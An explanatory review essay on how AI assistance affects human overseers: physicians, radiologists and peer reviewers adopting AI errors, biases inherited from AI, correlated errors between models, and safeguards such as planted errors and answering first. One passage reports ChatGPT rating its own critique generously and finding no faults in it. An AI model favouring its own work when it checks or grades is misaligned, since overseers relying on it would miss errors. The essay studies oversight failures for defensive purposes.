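A study of skin disease provides the unaided baseline missing from the trial in Pakistan. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from textbooks and guidelines. They rated whether each passage supported the answer and could then change their own. The counts in the paper make it possible to separate the questions the AI got right from those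 it got wrong:

| | Physicians alone | After seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right, on all 736 responses | 71% | 83% |
| Right, where the AI was right (644) | 73% | 90% |
| Right, where the AI was wrong (92) | 52% | 34% |
| Correlation with the AI's errors | 0.15 | 0.49 |

The physicians got more answers right with the AI's advice, but they also became less independent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. All 110 corrections were on questions the AI had got right. When the AI was wrong, no one who had started with a wrong answer corrected it. Recording their own answers first didn't prevent the harm, and there was no comparison group to show whether it reduced it.

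Citations seemed to strongly affect whether physicians kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. Physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited passages seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. Chanda and colleagues think passages about the right disease or drug made wrong answers look well supported, even though the passages didn't establish that the answers were right.

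However, physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer. Those it had already persuaded may have rated its sources more highly, in which case the citations didn't cause the change of mind. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing this by pairing right and wrong answers with good and bad citations. Other kinds of explanation haven't reliably protected clinicians either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

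### Large gains with some new errors

The same AI assistant can remove many errors and add a few. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined how radiologists classify plaque, the deposits in the arteries of the neck. Type VI plaques, which have bled or have a damaged surface, carry a higher risk of stroke. Two junior and two senior radiologists used written scan reports from 200 patients to sort 400 arteries into six classes, first alone and later with language models.

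The juniors' most common mistake was to put type VI plaques in a less dangerous class, IV–V. They did this 88 times when working alone and 21 times with the model DeepSeek-R1. With DeepSeek-R1, overall accuracy rose from 62% to 88% for juniors and from 77% to 92% for seniors.

Of the juniors' 800 readings, 33 (4.1%) were right without AI and wrong with it. The totals imply that about seven times as many, 241, changed from wrong to right. Most of the new errors were in borderline cases. In 12 of the 33, the juniors put a type IV–V plaque in the more dangerous class, which could lead to unnecessary follow-up. In four they made the reverse mistake, which is more dangerous. Wang and colleagues see signs of automation bias in these changes, but some may be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always judge a borderline case the same way twice.

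DeepSeek-R1 alone was right on 87% of a larger set of arteries that included these 400. The juniors' accuracy with its help was almost the same, so they may have mostly adopted its answers, while the seniors seem to have corrected some of them.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. All four radiologists worked without AI first, so some of the gain may have come from practice. They never saw the scans, and the answer key came from experts who had read the same reports, so a mistake in a report would not have lowered anyone's score. The study measures how well people turn a written description into a category. A language model can help with that more easily than with finding the plaque on a scan.

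### Helping patients and catching the AI's failures

The ratio of seven corrections to each new error doesn't measure how well the radiologists catch the assistant's mistakes. It may still justify a hospital's decision to use the assistant, depending on how serious the errors are.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right across 5,264 readings of lung tissue with AI help. The AI's suggestion was wrong in only 120 readings, but in 93 of those the reader gave the same wrong diagnosis.

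In 81 of the 93 readings that ended in the AI's wrong diagnosis, the reader had also been wrong without the AI. Wrong advice therefore turned only 12 right diagnoses into the AI's wrong ones, a very small harm by that measure. Yet readers avoided the AI's mistake in at most 27 of 120 readings, less than a quarter. They were poor at catching its errors mainly because they found the same cases hard, rather than because they deferred to it, and warnings about automation bias wouldn't fix that.

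Larger trials have found benefits for patients without measuring oversight in this way. In the Swedish MASAI trial described earlier, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Sánchez reports that screening with AI also found 80.5% of the cancers known by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% under double reading, with no rise in false alarms. The trial didn't assess whether fewer women died of breast cancer. These results reflect the combined performance of radiologists and AI, and they are compatible with radiologists having become worse at finding the cancers that the AI misses, as the NHS readers did.

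But the benefit can disappear if the AI gets worse and nobody notices. Hundreds of American hospitals used a system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. According to Sánchez, an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays later found that the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

Doctors see such alerts one patient at a time, so they can't easily tell how often a system is wrong overall. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share the job of detecting malfunctions, because they can track results across many patients. This would help detect a fall in overall accuracy, but it would be less useful against a rare error in a single case, where the doctor may be the only person who could catch it.

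## Whether people coached by the same AI make the same mistakes

A hospital can guard against one doctor's mistakes by asking a second doctor to check the case. This works less well if both doctors have learned from the same AI or are reading its advice, because they may make the same mistakes.

AI can make people more alike in their wording, opinions or errors, and one kind of similarity can occur without the others. For example, two reviewers who describe a bug in the same words have still both found it, and people who have picked up the same opinion of social media can disagree about whether a proof works. Only shared errors directly weaken a check, because the other people then miss what one person misses. Similar wording, like that of the call-centre workers, is at most a reason to look for shared errors.

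### Agreement with and without shared errors

People can also agree more because they are right more often. Suppose two people answer the same yes-or-no questions. The table compares how they do alone with two things an assistant might do to them (the numbers are invented):

| | Each person is right | They agree | Both are wrong | Correlation between their errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 52% | 16% | 0 |
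| Assistant removes errors, and the rest are unrelated | 90% | 82% | 1% | 0 |
| Assistant removes errors, but the rest mostly coincide | 90% | 94% | 7% | 0.67 |

Agreement rises sharply in both assisted cases, but in the first of them a second opinion is still as independent as before. The correlation separates the two because it allows for accuracy. Two people who each err 10% of the time would both be wrong on 1% of questions by chance. In the bottom row they are both wrong on 7%, so the correlation is

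(0.07 − 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.67

Researchers can calculate this only if they know the right answers, and many studies of AI and similarity have no answer key.

Unaided people also make the same mistakes as one another, because some errors are hard to see. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. A fair test therefore compares coached and unaided people on the same cases, instead of assuming that unaided people's errors are independent.

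### Biases that outlast the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) made this comparison with an invented disease. Participants looked at squares filled with dark and light cells and decided whether each "tissue sample" was diseased, depending on which colour was more common. A simulated AI was right about 50 of the 60 samples. It was wrong about all ten samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, although the correct answer was fairly easy to see.

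The first experiment had 169 psychology students. Those working alone misclassified an average of 0.69 of these ten samples, while those who saw the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.21. The difference is 0.59 standard deviations, which is usually considered a medium effect.

The assisted students still rejected the wrong advice almost four times out of five. The AI roughly tripled the individual error rate, but because it pushed all the students towards the same mistakes, it would raise a panel's error rate much more. If the ten samples were equally hard, a majority of five unaided students would get about 0.3% of them wrong, and a majority of five assisted students about 7.5%, roughly 25 times as many.

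The second experiment, with 199 people, tested whether the bias lasted. Half of them classified 60 samples with the AI and half without it, and then everyone classified 25 more alone. People who had used the AI kept making its errors in those last 25.

Unlike someone who has lost skill in general, someone who has inherited a bias may do well on most cases and fail only where the AI fails, so a test on randomly chosen cases could easily miss the problem. The experiments used a simple rule, a fictitious disease and people with no professional experience of the task, so they show that people can inherit an AI's bias but not how common this is among trained overseers.

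There is a hint of this in real medical work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after they had repeatedly seen an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria and unintentionally adopted them. Coaching is supposed to pass on good criteria this way, but clinicians would learn flawed criteria in the same way.

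Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found a similar effect in experiments with 1,401 people. Those who repeatedly interacted with a biased AI became more biased themselves, across several kinds of task and algorithm, including a widely used image generator. Glickman and Sharot note that AI judgements tend to vary less than human ones. People can learn a mistake more easily from an AI that always makes it than from a colleague whose mistakes vary from day to day.

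Warnings seem to help with this kind of bias, judging by the title of the paper on them, but they have done much less for people who write with AI.

### Suggestions that change opinions and style

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

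A follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same effect in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions among the topics. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text.

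The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in their opinions, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Scientific American adds that participants tended not to think the suggestions were biased or to notice that their views had changed.

Warnings may work better when people classify samples than when they judge arguments, because they can look at a sample again. Someone warned about a biased argument on the death penalty has no picture to check it against. If this explanation is right, warnings would help overseers most with errors they can verify immediately, and least with judgements of quality or importance. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same warning in both kinds of task.

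*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that the shift happens when people who write with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memory for ideas and start evaluating and extending the assistant's. OpenAI's contractors did something similar when they kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments more often than they added their own. Two people who react to the same list can disagree about every item on it and still overlook the same things, because neither is thinking about what the list leaves out.

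AI can also make people's writing styles more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that suggestions pulled writing towards Western norms. According to the summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), for example, Indian authors described Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exoticised terms. *When Stereotypes GTG* also cites research in which the similarity of people's essays depended on how varied the assistant's suggestions were, so developers have some control over the effect.

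None of these writing studies tested whether people missed more errors. A narrower style doesn't make anyone worse at judging whether code runs, but it could matter to someone checking a model's account of a local festival, if the details they leave out of their own description are the ones that would have exposed a mistake.

### Peer reviewers who use AI

Scientific peer review comes closer to oversight. Several experts look for faults in the same paper and write separate reports, and many now use language models to do this.

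*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) studied 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and new reviews by AI agents. It found that AI reviewers tend to write similar reviews and lack the variety of perspectives of human reviewers. But it compared whole reviews, so its results don't show whether the AI reviewers raised the same problems or only wrote in the same style.

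In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used the language model GPT-6 Luna to list every criticism in each review and group those that described the same problem in the same part of the paper. Gusev defines overlap as the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. If one reviewer raises five problems, another raises eight and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
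|---|---|---|
| Overlap between two reviews of a paper | 12.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems raised per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Different problems raised by three reviewers together | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems added by the third reviewer | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Reviews flagged as written or edited by AI | 45% | 63% |

The jump from one year to the next has other possible causes. The form's request changed from weaknesses in 2026 to "critical" weaknesses in 2027, which may have steered reviewers towards the same main faults. The number of papers in the sample also doubled, and if many of the extra ones were weak, reviewers may have had more obvious faults to agree on. Overlap between two reviews also rose when the detector had flagged neither, from 10.8% to 14.5%.

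Comparing reviews of the same paper avoids both problems. In 2026 and 2027, two flagged reviews of a paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of it. In five groups of journals, mostly outside computer science, the gap was 5.4 points. Style explains little of these gaps, since measured overlap rose by less than one point when Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews while keeping their points.

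The comparison still can't prove that AI caused the overlap, because reviewers chose whether to use it. Reviewers who know a subject less well may rely more on AI and also tend to raise the obvious points. The detector is also imprecise and flags about 40% of reviews that a human wrote and a model only polished.

There is also no independent record of which criticisms were correct. Two reviewers who raise the same problem may both be right, and some of the lost criticisms may have been mistaken or trivial. The number of different problems raised fell by about 5%, from 19.9 to 19.0, and a third reviewer in 2027 still added more than five that the other two hadn't raised. Gusev's results are good evidence that AI-assisted reviewers look at more of the same things, but weaker evidence that they miss the same serious flaws.

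### Two randomised trials

Randomised trials can separate the effect of AI from the habits of people who choose to use it. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive private feedback from a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system pointed out vague comments, misunderstandings and rude remarks. The researchers designed it not to suggest new criticisms, so reviewers still chose what to criticise.

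Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those not selected to receive it. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. These cases came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows how the feedback can help willing reviewers rather than typical ones. The feedback didn't clearly affect average score changes or acceptance rates.

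Thakkar and colleagues didn't report whether reviews became less varied. In Gusev's figures, overlap at ICLR was 8.9% in 2024 and 9.1% in 2025, the year of the trial. Offering half of all reviewers feedback from the same AI therefore didn't visibly make them raise the same problems, though most of those reviewers ignored it. The researchers randomly divided the papers into those where all, half or none of the reviews were due to receive feedback, so comparing overlap between the three groups could give a better answer.

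The second trial took place at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. For 16,877 papers, the authors had agreed to let reviewers use AI to understand the papers and polish their reviews, but not to judge the papers. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to reviewers who weren't allowed to use AI at all. According to Kim and colleagues, the average score was 3.31 out of 6 under the ban and 3.32 without it, and acceptance rates were almost the same.

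However, many reviewers broke the rules, so the trial compared some AI use with somewhat more AI use. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported using one in a prohibited way. A detector classified 59% of sampled reviews as human-written for papers moved to the ban and 37% for papers under the looser policy.

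This may explain why the trial disagrees with earlier research. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025), in *The AI Review Lottery*, found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 raised papers' scores. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) puts the increase at about 0.14 points over human reviews of the same paper. If AI adds that much, a 22-percentage-point difference in use would change the average score by only about 0.03 points, too little for the trial to rule out. A tilt towards higher scores would be a shared error, because adding more reviewers with the same tilt doesn't cancel it.

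Average scores are also a weak test of independence, since reviewers could become more alike without becoming more generous. The spread of papers' average scores is a better test. If AI led a paper's reviewers to lean the same way, their differences would cancel out less and these averages would spread further apart. Their standard deviation was 0.72 under the looser policy and 0.74 under the ban, which shows no sign of this effect. AI could still have made reviewers more alike if it also made individual scores less extreme, which would narrow the spread.

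### Four reviewers and one critique

In these trials, reviewers used AI in different ways or received feedback on their own reviews. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tried a much stronger form of coaching, in which everyone started from the same AI critique.

One test used a paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025, after its four reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper without giving a score. Four new reviewers, three researchers and a doctoral student, read the critique and scored the paper. They could also read the paper, and two did. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6.

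Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have drawn everyone towards the middle. That is plausible, but four people and one paper can only suggest an effect. The researchers also picked this paper partly because its original reviewers disagreed unusually strongly, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without AI. A control group of four people who read only the paper would have shown how much disagreement to expect without AI.

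The narrower scores were not clearly worse, either. On ICLR's scale, 5 means just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. Three of the four coached reviewers scored the paper below the threshold, in line with the conference's decision to reject it, while three of the original four scored it above. An editor who saw 5, 5, 5 and 6 might reasonably conclude that the paper was borderline, but could be too confident in that conclusion, because the four scores rest largely on a single reading of the paper by one model.

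### Whether a different model helps

Using an assistant from a different developer than the system under review can make overseers more independent of that system. But if they all use the same assistant, they share its blind spots and are no more independent of each other. Giving each overseer a different assistant would address both problems, provided the assistants make different mistakes.

People coached by the same AI often don't make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If there are four options and the models pick their wrong answers at random, they should agree a third of the time. The measure leaves out questions that either model gets right, so two models can't look alike just because both know a lot.

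The errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, so changing the developer helps somewhat. But they were also more strongly correlated between more accurate models. A company that chooses an accurate assistant is therefore likely to get one that makes similar mistakes to other accurate models, perhaps including the model it wants to check. This fits what Hossain and colleagues found among the strongest AI judges.

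Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also correct for accuracy, but their measure includes agreement on right answers and the probabilities that models assign to each option. Correcting for accuracy doesn't rule out every innocent explanation for shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* points out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so two good models may both choose the same near miss. An overseer who relies on one of them to check the other will overlook that mistake, whatever its cause.

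According to Gusev, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that AI-written reviews of papers in the *Nature* family of journals share more criticisms with one another than human-written reviews do.

How much variety a panel loses this way depends on how many pairs of its members are both AIs. A panel of four has six pairs. None of them consists of two AIs if the panel has one AI, but one does if it has two, three do if it has three, and all six do if it has four. The same arithmetic applies when people take their criticisms from AI, so the loss of variety can grow faster than AI use. At ICLR, the share of flagged reviews rose from 45% to 63% in a year. If these reviews were spread at random, the share of pairs in which both were flagged would have roughly doubled, from 20% to 39%.

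### Models that grade their own work

The overlap in mistakes is greatest when a model checks itself. In an extra test, Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to score the paper from its own critique and to look for faults in that critique. It gave the paper an 8, while the four people who read the same critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. It found no faults in its own critique, although it had found at least one in each of the four human reviews.

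Wang and colleagues think ChatGPT may prefer its own work. The score of 8 is weak evidence, because ChatGPT also inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from the human reviews and may just be generous. The missing faults are stronger evidence, but ChatGPT's critique may have been more careful than the human ones. Asking people to look for faults in all five texts without knowing who wrote them would help settle the question.

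A separate AI judge can have a similar problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes an AI that rated criticisms made by other AI reviewers. Three of the reviewers had raised the same concern about replication in one paper. The judge rated all three versions as significant, for nearly identical reasons, while human experts consistently considered them only marginally significant. Someone who saw only the AI verdicts would have seen three reviewers and a judge agree that the concern was significant.

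Research on AI and independence now faces this difficulty too. Gusev used one language model to measure whether language models make reviewers more alike, and two others wrote all the paper's code and text. The first model listed the problems in each review, and it found 94–97% of the passages that people had marked. It also decided whether two reviewers had raised the same problem. The overlap figures depend on this step, but Gusev had no human labels to check it against. Three other models repeated the step and found similar gaps between flagged and unflagged reviews, but Gusev acknowledges that all the models could be making the same mistakes.

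## Ways to keep an assisted overseer independent, and how to test them

Employers can do something about shared mistakes, for example by changing when people see the AI's advice or how often they work without it. Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen safeguards in six groups. They ran no tests of their own, and the evidence for most of the list is thin:

| Group | Safeguards | Evidence that they help people catch AI errors |
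|---|---|---|
| Friction | Recording one's own answer first; choosing whether and when to see the AI's; questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?"; confirming risky steps | Tested. Mixed results for answering first; most of Anthropic's testers confirmed a dangerous command |
| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do alone; reviewing related changes together; automatic checks; interfaces that direct attention | Indirect. Developers who read diffs were less likely to approve some risky actions without close review |
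| Monitoring | Tracking review time, disagreement and requests for evidence*; planted errors; audits; comparing the agent's style with signs of fatigue*; AI agents that watch for lapses | Planted errors reveal what people miss, but it is less clear that they make people more careful |
| Training | Work without AI; learning which errors to expect; learning to notice one's own lapses | Doctors who had taken an AI course still followed bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group |
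| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Indirect. Testers refused a dangerous command less often late in a session |
| Roles | Qualified overseers; separating them from people who gain by approval; no rewards for volume | Indirect. Case histories and an experiment on company loyalty |

(Mitchell and colleagues devised the two items with an asterisk.)

Breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and audits don't depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment, so they should keep working after that judgement has weakened. Adding friction to slow the overseer down works only if the overseer responds by thinking. Employers can also change the help itself, by showing the AI's evidence without its verdict or by using an assistant built on another model.

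### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The best-known test of cognitive forcing is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). It analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, while others saw it only after answering the question themselves, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

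The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient. The last row follows from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing its suggestion. The three kinds of forcing didn't clearly differ, so answering before seeing the suggestion may be no better than a pause.

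Forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right, though this figure is uncertain. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would raise overall accuracy only where the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. Forcing may still be worthwhile if missing an error does far more damage than rejecting a good answer.

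People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most from them, but trusted and liked them less than the simple designs.

Choosing ingredients is very different from professional oversight, and answering first did not help the doctors who classified heart sounds. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that answering first may still preserve diagnostic skill, although it takes longer. It also leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer, which an employer can use to see how often people give up correct answers. These records may understate how well people do without the AI, though, because someone who knows they can revise an answer may put less effort into the first one.

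### Alerts after a person has cleared a case

Another approach keeps the AI's finding hidden until the person has decided that nothing is wrong. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes large-scale use of this method in Germany's breast screening programme. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had classified as highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked the area. The radiologist could then change the decision or keep it.

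The study covered 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they didn't call back more women for further tests. But the improvement can't be attributed to the alerts alone. The same software also labelled some mammograms as normal before anyone read them, and radiologists chose whether to use it, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the two groups.

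An alert of this kind avoids a problem that seemed to affect the NHS readers, who found fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked. If the AI shows nothing until the radiologist has decided, the absence of a mark can't reassure them during the first reading, but the "normal" labels bring that problem back.

Alerts also can't correct false alarms, because they only add findings. A radiologist who expects an alert after every mistake may search less carefully. A hospital could check for this by switching the alerts off on randomly chosen days, telling the radiologists, and comparing their first readings with those on other days.

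### Practice without AI, and rotation

The World Economic Forum article compares overseers to pilots, who must regularly fly without autopilot, and argues that employers should make practice without AI compulsory. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, similarly includes periodic tests of the decisions people make without the system in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026).

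The Polish colonoscopy study leaves it unclear how much practice without AI would be enough. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors still did 47% of examinations without it. If their detection rate fell because they lost skill, working without AI almost half the time did not prevent the loss. If they had only become less attentive, they may have needed a longer unbroken period without AI rather than more days without it.

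Overseers who practise without the AI on real cases give up its help on those cases. Using old cases with known answers avoids this and lets the employer score the results. These cases should include the kinds of error that the AI misses, since overseers will have to find those alone.

The EDPS checklist recommends moving people between tasks so that they don't get too used to any one of them, and suggests workload limits and rest periods after demanding decisions. The drop in refusals late in Anthropic testers' sessions is a reason to try shorter shifts, though it doesn't prove they would work.

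Overseers who frequently rotate between tasks may never become good at any of them. Rotation also won't remove a bias they have learned from the AI. Participants in the experiment with an invented disease kept making the AI's errors after they stopped getting its help, so overseers who move between teams that use the same assistant would take the bias with them. Bringing in someone who has never used the assistant would help more.

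### Planted errors

Airport security has a well-developed version of this safeguard. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught each one. This gives screeners practice at spotting threats they might otherwise almost never see. EDPS says it keeps them alert, but gives no figures.

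Mitchell and colleagues, writing about AI agents, suggest that when an overseer misses a planted error, the employer could give them a break, a different task or more training. Developers could also use the results to decide which approvals to trust. If an overseer has just missed several planted errors, the developer could leave that person's recent approvals out of the training data. This would weaken the loop in which tired overseers' approvals shape the next model.

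Reliable results require many planted errors. If an overseer misses 4 out of 20, the observed miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. With 20 misses out of 100, the range narrows to 13–29%. At one planted error per 100 cases, an overseer would have to judge 10,000 cases to reach that precision. Combining results from several people is quicker, but it hides the differences between them.

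The choice of planted errors matters as much as the number. If a company asks its assistant to invent them, the test may mainly cover mistakes the assistant can identify. Real errors that earlier reviews missed would make a harder and more useful test. The company should also count how many good outputs overseers reject, because an overseer who rejects everything would catch every error.

The EDPS checklist recommends planting errors only where this won't harm anyone or make overseers perform worse. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could later use to judge staff. Overseers who know their jobs depend on their scores may learn to spot planted errors instead of real ones.

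### Separating the checker from people who gain by approval

A person can recognise an error and still have a reason to let it through. EDPS gives the example of Robodebt, an Australian system that sent debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but targets rewarded them for the number they issued, and many sent them without reviewing them properly. In Poland, some managers at public employment offices discouraged or prohibited staff from overriding a system that sorted job seekers into categories.

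EDPS also describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The study supports the concern about incentives, but it didn't test whether a separate checker would have done better.

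The law firm DLA Piper notes that disagreeing with a system may require more justification than agreeing with it, which would give overseers an incentive to agree. An employer could ask for a short reason in both cases. People who use coding agents have a stronger incentive to approve, because they want the agent to finish their own task.

Separation costs money, and an outside checker may not know enough about the work. A checker whose only job is to find faults may also reject too much. For important decisions, EDPS suggests having two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. This keeps their judgments independent of each other, but much less so if both have seen the same AI verdict.

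### Three measures of independence

To find out whether a safeguard works, an employer needs cases with known answers. Suppose there are 1,000, and the AI is wrong on 100 of them. The employer has overseers judge the cases without the AI, and has a comparable group judge the same cases with it. These results are invented:

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, all 1,000 cases | 200 | 100 |
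| Wrong verdicts, 100 cases the AI gets wrong | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong verdicts, 900 cases the AI gets right | 170 | 40 |
| Correlation with the AI's errors | 0.08 | 0.56 |

With the AI's help, people make half as many mistakes overall as they do unaided, but twice as many on the cases the AI gets wrong. Testers can detect this over-reliance only by also measuring how people perform without the AI.

The correlation comes from this formula:

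r = (b − ha) / √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a))

Here h is the share of cases the human gets wrong, a is the share the AI gets wrong, and b is the share both get wrong. With the AI's help, r = (0.06 − 0.10 × 0.10) / 0.09, or about 0.56.

Each measure can mislead when used alone. The correlation depends on how often the AI errs, so it can change even if overseers behave the same way. If the AI were wrong on only 1% of cases, and people still accepted 60% of its wrong outputs and rejected good ones as often as before, the correlation would fall from 0.56 to about 0.25. Employers should compare correlations only on the same set of cases, and report with them the share of wrong outputs that people accept.

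Repeating the unaided test over time would help distinguish two kinds of dependence. If the correlation between overseers' errors and the AI's is high only when the AI's answer is on the screen, the overseers are deferring to it. If the correlation also rises when they work alone, they may have learned to make the AI's mistakes. Overseers who learned the job with AI have no baseline from before they used it, so the employer would have to compare them with people who have never used it.

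### Why 95% agreement doesn't prove much

Many organisations know how often people agree with the system but lack the other numbers they need. Spanish police, for example, use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases.

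The figure is older than that suggests, because Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) took it from a 2014 study. The auditors had no access to the system or its data. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers can raise the score by hand if they think the risk is higher. Eticas uses the figure both for the share of scores left unchanged and for the share of officers who didn't change them. These are different measures, because the same share of scores could be left unchanged whether every officer overrode one score in twenty or one officer in twenty overrode all of theirs.

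EDPS says that the high rate may reflect trust in the system but raises questions about how independently officers judge. An invented example shows why the rate can't settle the matter. Suppose a system makes 2,000 yes-or-no decisions and a person overturns 100 of them, so they agree 95% of the time:

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs overturned | Good outputs overturned | Final decisions that are wrong |
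|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful overseer | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Good system, passive overseer | 100 | 5 | 95 | 190 |
| Poor system, passive overseer | 400 | 20 | 80 | 460 |

The passive overseers overturn one output in twenty without looking at it. All three rows have the same agreement rate, but the last has 23 times as many wrong final decisions as the first.

A second review of some accepted outputs would distinguish the three cases. The EDPS checklist gives sampling 10% of decisions as an example. A reviewer who checked a random 10% of the 1,900 accepted outputs would expect to find about 1 error in the first case, 10 in the second and 38 in the third. The reviewer shouldn't see the AI's verdict or use the same assistant.

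This is harder for VioGén because nobody knows the right answer at the time. If the police protect a woman because her score is high and no attack follows, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that Spain's government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system works and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

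### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply these systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware that they may trust the output automatically or too much, which the article calls "automation bias".

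These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit and law enforcement. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products.

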